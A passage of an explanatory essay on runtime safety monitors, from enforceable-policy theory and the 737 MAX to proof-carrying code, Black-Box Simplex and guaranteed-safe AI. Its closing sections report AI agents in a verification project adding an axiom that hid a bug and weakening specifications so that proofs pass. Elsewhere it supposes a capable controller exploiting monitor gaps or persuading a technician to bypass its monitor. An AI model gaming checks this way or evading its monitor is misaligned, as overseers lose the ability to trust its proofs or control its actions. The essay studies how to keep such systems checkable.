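A rule that meets these requirements is a safety property. One example is "Send no messages after reading a file", which a monitor can enforce with only one bit of memory. "Every customer who pays gets served" is not a safety property, because a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller may still do nothing. Schneider notes that Rushby had reached the same conclusion informally, and only for kernels.

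A monitor can guarantee a reactor trip because the monitor and its backup action carry out the trip themselves. This may look like an exception, since a trip is a good thing that has to happen. The guarantee depends on the monitor and backup action working when needed, so the magnets and control rods are part of the trusted computing base.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. One is "Nobody waits more than 10 seconds for a file", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting stops the count too, and the monitor can enforce it.

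In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this observation into an exact condition. They separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A rule is enforceable if and only if every action that can break it is preventable. A monitor can enforce "After a failure, allow no login for three time units" because it can refuse logins. "Deliver within three time units of a request" is unenforceable because the monitor can't stop time from passing.

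A monitor also can't enforce "the car never hits the wall" if it can only block commands at the last moment, because by then the car's own motion will cause the crash. Engineers therefore enforce the stricter rule that the car must always have room to stop. A command to keep driving would break this rule, and the monitor can replace that command. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid harmless behaviour or, at the extreme, all behaviour.

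### Monitors that edit commands

A monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce more policies than a monitor that can only halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analysed monitors that can suppress actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then release them once the series is complete and valid. Databases handle transactions similarly.

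This is enough to enforce some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually run an audit". The monitor releases no actions until the audit arrives. If it never arrives, no action has taken effect outside the monitor, so the rule is not broken.

The monitor cannot enforce the rule "every file that is opened must eventually be closed" if the program can use several files at once. The program might always open the next file before closing the last one, so the files would never all be closed at once and the monitor could never release the actions it is holding. With only one file, the rule is enforceable. In general, the method works for rules that an endless run obeys exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings obey them.

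Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Most commands to a moving machine are like this, since braking 5 seconds late is not the same as braking now. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) therefore studies monitors for control loops. Such a monitor must immediately issue a command for every one it receives, and it may change a command only if the original would break the rule.

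Because these monitors cannot delay commands, they can enforce only safety properties, and they need an acceptable command at every step. They can enforce "Never apply the throttle and the brake together" because they can always drop the throttle command. Suppose instead that a car must never stop on a railway crossing and never pass the red light just beyond it. A car already on the crossing may have no acceptable command left, so the monitor has to keep the car off the crossing until there is space on the other side.

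There is also time between checks. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) notes that earlier frameworks work with discrete systems or check only at intervals, while a physical machine moves continuously. The wall monitor allows for the worst the controller could do before the next check.

Monitors that edit are also harder to combine. Several halting monitors together enforce all their rules, because any of them can stop the program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), about the computers that run factory equipment, cites a proof that enforcement doesn't combine this way in general. For example, a monitor that makes an aircraft climb away from the ground can conflict with one that makes it descend away from traffic.

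### What limited memory takes away

A small monitor can't store everything a machine has ever done. Schneider's example is a rule that a value must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires storing a number that grows without limit. Schneider expected such rules to be rare in practice, but *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) cites research that found some rules, though enforceable in theory, need an infeasible amount of memory.

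The wording of a rule greatly affects how much memory the monitor needs. "The total dose never exceeds 200 units" needs one byte, if the monitor counts in whole units and stops the beam at 200. "Never accept the same command number twice" needs a list of every number used so far. A million four-byte numbers take up 4 megabytes, more than the working memory of the STM32V8 microcontroller. If the engineer instead requires each number to be higher than the last, the monitor stores only the most recent one.

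*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines monitors that record which events have happened but not their order. Tracking ten kinds of event this way takes ten bits, however long the machine runs. If a rule allows only the sequences *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, the monitor has the same record after the first two steps of either one. To permit both sequences, it must accept either *c* or *d* as the third step, so it also accepts the forbidden sequence *a*, *b*, *d*.

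Many useful rules don't depend on the order of past events. For example, a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open a competitor's, and a program that has connected to the network may not read the user's private files.

A monitor that records only which events have happened can enforce "start the machine only if someone has closed the guard and pressed reset", but not "start the machine only if someone pressed reset *after* closing the guard", because it doesn't record the order. An engineer can fix this by adding a bit that the monitor sets only if the guard is already closed when someone presses reset. The monitor still needs very little memory, but what it stores has to suit the rule.

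### Stopping safely or continuing to operate

The backup action is easiest to design when the machine can safely stop. *Trains Elevators and Computer Science* (2010) recounts how Elisha Otis demonstrated an elevator brake in 1854 by riding up an open shaft and cutting the rope, and the brake caught the platform each time. On trains, air pressure holds spring-loaded brakes off, so losing the air stops the train. A reactor's control rods and a radiotherapy beam also become safe when they lose power. In machines like these, engineers can wire the monitor so that its own failure also stops the machine.

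An aircraft in flight can't make itself safe by shutting down. Its backup action needs power, working sensors and enough time, and a faulty monitor that triggers it can cause an accident. If two monitors disagree, a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft has to determine which one is right. With a third monitor, it can take a majority vote.

For some machines, stopping is safer than continuing but still carries a risk. Ammann's traffic light can switch to flashing signals, but he counts an interruption of service as a safety concern in itself. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a similar problem for an aircraft that uses a neural network and a camera to steer along a runway or taxiway. Stopping keeps the aircraft on the pavement but may block a runway. The monitor can therefore also slow the aircraft, which shortens its stopping distance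 and gives the network time to improve its estimate. In one demonstration, engineers deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A trusted function that can override people can itself be a hazard. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s, because its new engines changed how it handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated a high angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was not a monitor guarding an untrusted controller, but like many monitors, it was simple and could act against the pilots' commands.

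The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. A false reading set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the crash killed 157 people.

MCAS did what its specification required on both flights, so a proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded without preventing either crash. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) had already set out the principle that Boeing's design violated: designers should first make sure that no single failure can cause an accident, then that no likely combination of failures can.

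Boeing's revised MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. It also compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree, which is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A monitor that guards an untrusted controller can't switch itself off, because the controller would then have no guard. It needs a third sensor or a backup action that doesn't depend on the disputed reading.

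The value of an override also depends on how often it acts wrongly. Suppose a controller makes 10 fatal errors per million hours, and a monitor prevents 99 per cent of them but causes one fatal accident per million hours itself. The total number of fatal accidents per million hours falls from 10 to 1.1. If the controller makes only 0.1 fatal errors per million hours, the same monitor raises the total from 0.1 to about 1.

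### Can the monitor stay simple?

The most serious objection to small monitors is that a useful one may have to be as complex as the controller. Ammann concedes that a kernel about as complex as the rest of the software would have little practical advantage. Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

Checking is often easier than controlling. For example, the engine monitor needs only an upper limit on torque. Engineers can also choose a stricter rule that is easier to check, such as the light curtain's rule that the robot stops for any object.

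Another reply is to split the monitor into parts. Cofer's taxiing system estimates the aircraft's position in three ways, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and motion sensors. Each method is much simpler than a neural network, and engineers can verify it separately. Cofer also defines complexity by how hard something is to verify, so a large monitor can be simple. The collision-avoidance table is an example, since a program can check a compressed version against it entry by entry.

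These replies work when engineers can state the danger in measurable terms. They don't help a robot that has to tell bleach from water in an unlabelled bottle, because the monitor needs the same kind of perception as the controller.

The backup action can be harder to simplify than the monitor. Cofer's taxiing aircraft can slow down or stop, which takes little software. For a later project on avoiding other aircraft in flight, his team planned to use a conventional avoidance function as its backup, which has to find a safe route through the traffic.

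## What changes when the controller becomes more capable

The wall monitor in the first section accounts for the worst command the car's engine can carry out. A more capable controller can't send a worse one, so the proof covers that controller too. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the same is true of run-time assurance in general. Schneider's limit on what monitors can enforce doesn't depend on how capable the controller is either.

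A valid proof about the monitor still holds when the controller becomes more capable, whereas tests of one controller are weak evidence about its successor. But the proof depends on five premises: every command must pass through the monitor, the model of the machine must be accurate, the sensor readings must be correct, the safety rule must cover the harm it is meant to prevent, and the backup action must work. A more capable controller may make one of these premises false.

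### Which premises come under pressure

A controller can exploit a gap in the monitor without having bad intentions. Many learned controllers improve by trial and error, with a reward for results such as fast deliveries. If using the gap makes deliveries faster, training will favour behaviour that uses it.

A more capable controller can run into errors in the model of the machine more often. Suppose the model is wrong in one situation in a million, and the machine meets 1,000 situations a day. A controller with no preference among situations would meet the error about once every three years, but one that can save time by entering the wrongly modeled situation may return to it every day.

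The size of the error matters more as well. Suppose the wall monitor assumes the car can slow by 5 metres per second every second, but worn brakes slow it by only 4.5. At 10 metres per second, the monitor requires 11.6 metres to the wall, and the car may need 12.8 to stop. A cautious controller that always keeps 15 metres away never exposes the mistake, but one that drives up to the monitor's limit and accelerates until the brakes engage hits the wall at about 3.3 metres per second.

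Complete mediation is harder to guarantee if the controller can do more than send motor commands. A network that only outputs steering angles cannot bypass the monitor, but an agent that writes code and talks to staff might find a maintenance port that does, or convince a technician that the monitor is faulty and should be bypassed. A wired switch in the only power line closes off the maintenance port, but the agent could still persuade the technician.

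Sensors are safest when they are wired directly to the monitor. If the controller processes the camera images first, the monitor gets its information about the world from the system it is supposed to check. Even directly wired sensors have blind spots, such as when a robot arm carrying a large box hides a worker from a camera.

The rule is probably the weakest premise. A welding arm can injure people in only a few ways, and limits on speed and distance cover most of them. A robot that can follow any instruction can also mix chemicals, unlock doors or give a child the wrong medicine while moving at a safe speed. Each new ability adds harms that the old rule doesn't cover, even though the proof about that rule remains valid.

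The backup action can fail if it is used too often. Repeated hard braking, for example, heats the brakes and weakens them. The backup action can also become too disruptive to use. If a hospital or a power grid comes to depend on a very good controller, every shutdown does damage, which gives managers a reason to loosen the limits or switch the monitor off.

Several other premises still hold when the controller becomes more capable. Control rods fall at the same speed whichever program was running the reactor, and cosmic rays flip bits at the same rate. A monitor on its own chip also keeps its timing.

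### How often the monitor has to act

A monitor's failure statistics depend on the controller's behaviour, even if every premise holds at the start. A *demand* is an occasion on which a safety device has to act. A trip might have 0.002 dangerous failures a year, or one in 500 years, and each failure would stay hidden until the yearly test or the next demand.

On average, a failure happens halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half a year. The trip is therefore out of action 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 of the time. If a demand comes once a century, the accident rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

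If demands come constantly, nearly every failure leads to an accident before the next test, and the rate approaches the failure rate itself, 2 in 1,000 a year. This is 200 times higher, with the same trip and the same test schedule. For failure rate λ, demand rate *D* and test interval *T*, the number of accidents per year is

λ × [1 − (1 − *e*^(−*DT*)) / *DT*]

This assumes that demands come at random and that the first one after a failure causes an accident, after which engineers repair the trip.

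| Demands | Accidents per year, yearly tests | Accidents per year, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 0.00001 | 0.0000008 |
| One a year | 0.0007 | 0.00008 |
| One a month | 0.0018 | 0.0007 |
| One a day | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |

Monthly tests cut the accident rate twelvefold when demands are rare, but by only 3 per cent when demands come daily. With daily demands, the engineers would need a more reliable trip or a second, independent one.

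A hardware monitor's good record with a human operator may not carry over to a learned controller. Tests of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system put its failure rate below about 1 in 560 activations. That is excellent for a pilot who needs the system once in a career. If a learned pilot triggered it on every flight, the tests alone could not rule out a crash every 560 flights or so.

A more capable controller may trigger the monitor less often because it can predict and avoid unsafe states, especially if its training penalises interventions. But if its training rewards only speed, it may operate near the edge of the safe set, where the fastest route often runs, and trigger the monitor more often. The monitor can detect this by counting its own interventions, which takes only a few bytes of memory. It can then shut the controller down after, say, three interventions in an hour.

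### Plans and proofs that a small checker can verify

A strong controller can also help its monitor by supplying an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding safe routes for 15 aircraft through the same airspace is hard. Once the controller supplies the routes, the monitor only has to predict the aircraft's positions and check the distance between each of the 105 pairs at each time step.

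*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this idea to programs that an operating-system kernel receives from an untrusted source. In *proof-carrying code*, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

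The kernel can check that a program is safe regardless of who wrote it. If someone alters the program or its proof, the kernel rejects them unless the two still match, in which case the altered program is also safe. Necula and Lee tested this on small programs that filter network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those protected by other methods. The main difficulty was producing the proofs.

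For a moving machine, the controller can supply a plan instead of a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this to remove one of the hardest requirements of ordinary Simplex, a verified backup controller. In Black-Box Simplex, the monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already checked. Each cycle has four steps:

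1. The controller proposes a command.
2. A planner, which nobody has verified either, builds a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, and stays safe when the last command repeats for ever, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
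4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor then deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second, 11.5 metres from a wall, and each control step lasts 0.1 seconds. The controller proposes to drive on for one step, brake to a stop and hold the brakes. This takes 11 metres, 1 for driving on and 10 for braking, so the monitor accepts the plan. One step later the car is 10.5 metres from the wall. The controller proposes the same kind of plan, which again needs 11 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The car continues with the stored plan, which is now to brake, and stops half a metre from the wall.

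The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces the stored plan only with another safe plan, so the stored plan is always safe, whatever the controller and the planner produce. A monitor that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that a controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, and if the planner and the monitor always find and accept a safe plan when one exists.

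They tested the design on simulated F-16s spaced around a circle 70,000 or 90,000 feet across. All the aircraft flew at the same height towards the opposite side, so they would have met in the middle. The planner used the ACAS Xu networks described earlier, which previous researchers had trained for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

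| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With 15 aircraft, the traffic formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. This shows well that a monitor can produce safe behaviour from two unreliable components.

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept everyone more than 5,000 feet apart. The monitored system intervened less, so the aircraft closed most of that distance. With 15 aircraft, the margin was half a foot. That is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model matches the aircraft, but a gust of wind would eliminate it. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances. The monitor computed every position the robots might reach, which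 took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

The aircraft need far more computing. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose a new strategy every 2 seconds. This version was written in Python, so faster code would help, but a microcontroller is much slower than a laptop. So the design suits small hardware best when the machine is simple to simulate, like the car. The design also requires all the aircraft to follow the common plan.

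### AI-found flaws in the trusted part

Anyone can also use more capable models to look for flaws in the monitor's own software. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes in *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* that AI code analysis went from producing annoying "slop" in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026.

The results vary a lot between programs. Anthropic's Mythos model found a single vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's maintainer suggests in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the publicity around the model was a successful marketing stunt. Davis (2026) accepts in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that people are finding and exploiting new bugs quickly, but finds it unclear whether this is a radical shift or another technique that finds bugs older tools missed.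 Hardware security does not give complete protection either. Witts (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple's Flagship Security Feature* that researchers using Mythos bypassed Apple's hardware protection in under a week.

A monitor's small size is an advantage against a more capable controller. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. By that rule, a 500-line monitor would have about one bug, and an operating system with 20 million lines would have 20,000 to 60,000. Engineers have a reasonable chance of removing the monitor's one bug with a proof. The flaws that Anthropic reported in seL4 were in code that its proofs don't cover.

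Fixing a flaw in a monitor can take longer than finding it. A 2022 essay on the blog that carries *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* argued that machine learning would help attackers more than defenders, because people still had to analyse and correct each flaw, then test and deploy the fix. AI can now do some of that work. But a microcontroller in a car may have no safe way to receive an update, and a certified monitor needs new evidence after every change.

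### AI-written proofs

AI is also making the evidence easier to produce. In early 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that the project's specialised prover proved up to 77.6 per cent of a set of existing seL4 theorems. It also reported that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro could not prove a representative theorem about seL4, even after several rounds of error messages.

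A few months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof for its 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The first proof of seL4, a slightly larger kernel, took 11 person-years.

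Such comparisons need care because the effort depends heavily on what the specification requires. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. If the specification requires only a sorted list of the right length, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will pass.

The xv6 specification is fairly demanding. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers several processor cores, devices that write to memory directly, and power failures. One theorem shows that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything. Unlike some of seL4's proofs, the xv6 proofs don't show that one program can't learn another's secrets. The work uncovered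 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

A proof checker can reject a false proof, but it can't tell whether a theorem is worth proving. The agents exposed this weakness several times:

- **An added axiom.** An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. When one agent could not prove a file-system function, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug that it had not noticed.
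- **An empty theorem.** The first theorem about recovery after a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The project's notes recorded the problem in a long list, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked an agent whether the work was finished.
- **Weakened specifications.** When one file held both a function's specification and its proof, agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier.

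The remedies are simple. An automated job lists every axiom behind the main theorem, specifications go in their own files, and people read the main theorem closely. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design many of the abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The most useful result for monitors may be that an agent repaired the proofs within several hours each time the kernel changed. If agents can do the same for a monitor's proofs, engineers could correct a limit without putting off the new proof for months.

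### Models that draft monitors

Engineers can also have a model write the monitor before the machine runs. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loop in which the model proposes a rule or program and an independent tool checks it, returning any counterexample to the model. The model then stays outside the trusted computing base, provided the checker is small and trustworthy.

Suppose a model drafts the wall monitor's formula but leaves out the possibility that the car speeds up before the brakes take effect. At 10 metres per second, the draft requires 11.0 metres instead of 11.6. A solver would find the error and return an example, such as a car 11.1 metres from the wall that passes the check and crashes. But if the model uses a braking rate for dry roads and the car drives in the rain, the solver would not detect the error, because it takes the braking rate as given.

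The independent check is essential. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver to look for security flaws in code from seven models and found a mean vulnerability rate of 55.8 per cent, though newer models may write better code. Six industry tools together missed 97.8 per cent of the flaws that the solver had proved exploitable. When the models reviewed their own flawed code, they recognised 78.7 per cent of the proven flaws, so self-review helps but doesn't replace the solver.

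This way of working is now used for seL4 systems too. In the seL4 summit's abstracts, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes tools that let agents draft system models, contracts and code for autonomous aircraft and similar platforms. The tools generate run-time monitors from the contracts, including rules for R2U2. People still review the properties and audit the results.

### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

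Some researchers want to apply the same approach to powerful AI in general. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The wall monitor has a simple version of each in its equations of motion, its rule against hitting the wall and its short proof.

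The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had gone further in a 2023 paper, "Provably Safe Systems". They argued that proof is the only reliable way to control AI smarter than people, because no amount of intelligence can achieve what is mathematically impossible. Powerful AI would write the programs and proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple checker. They also proposed hardware that runs only when it has proof that the software meets its rules.

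Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. The original plan included training special AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so fast that training special ones no longer seemed worthwhile. The leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

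Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The new director, Nora Ammann, reports in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and begins with cybersecurity. Its original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. Machines remain a later target, using the familiar design of a controller, a monitor and a backup, with a proof of how they behave together.

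Dalrymple argues that a proof checker will be much harder for AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The xv6 project supports this for the proofs themselves, but its agents still added an axiom and weakened specifications. Nora Ammann accepts that trust increasingly rests on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people inspect them.

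Critics doubt that anyone can specify the physical world well enough. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that the detailed models and measurements needed for strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely to exist soon. Heiser argues that nobody can prove that a software specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal. Anjana Rajan, who led US national security policy on formal methods, warns in the summit abstracts that a whole system may remain unpredictable even if every component behaves exactly as proven.

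Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it overestimates the danger. ARIA wants its tools to handle uncertainty even when nobody knows the probabilities. The wall monitor can do this too. If it allows for any braking rate from 3 to 5 metres per second squared, it covers both wet and dry roads, but it has to start braking about 7 metres earlier.

This reply is convincing for brakes, where engineers can measure the range, but much less so for an AI that writes to millions of people. Nobody knows what range of human reactions to allow for, and a monitor that allowed for all of them would probably block every message.
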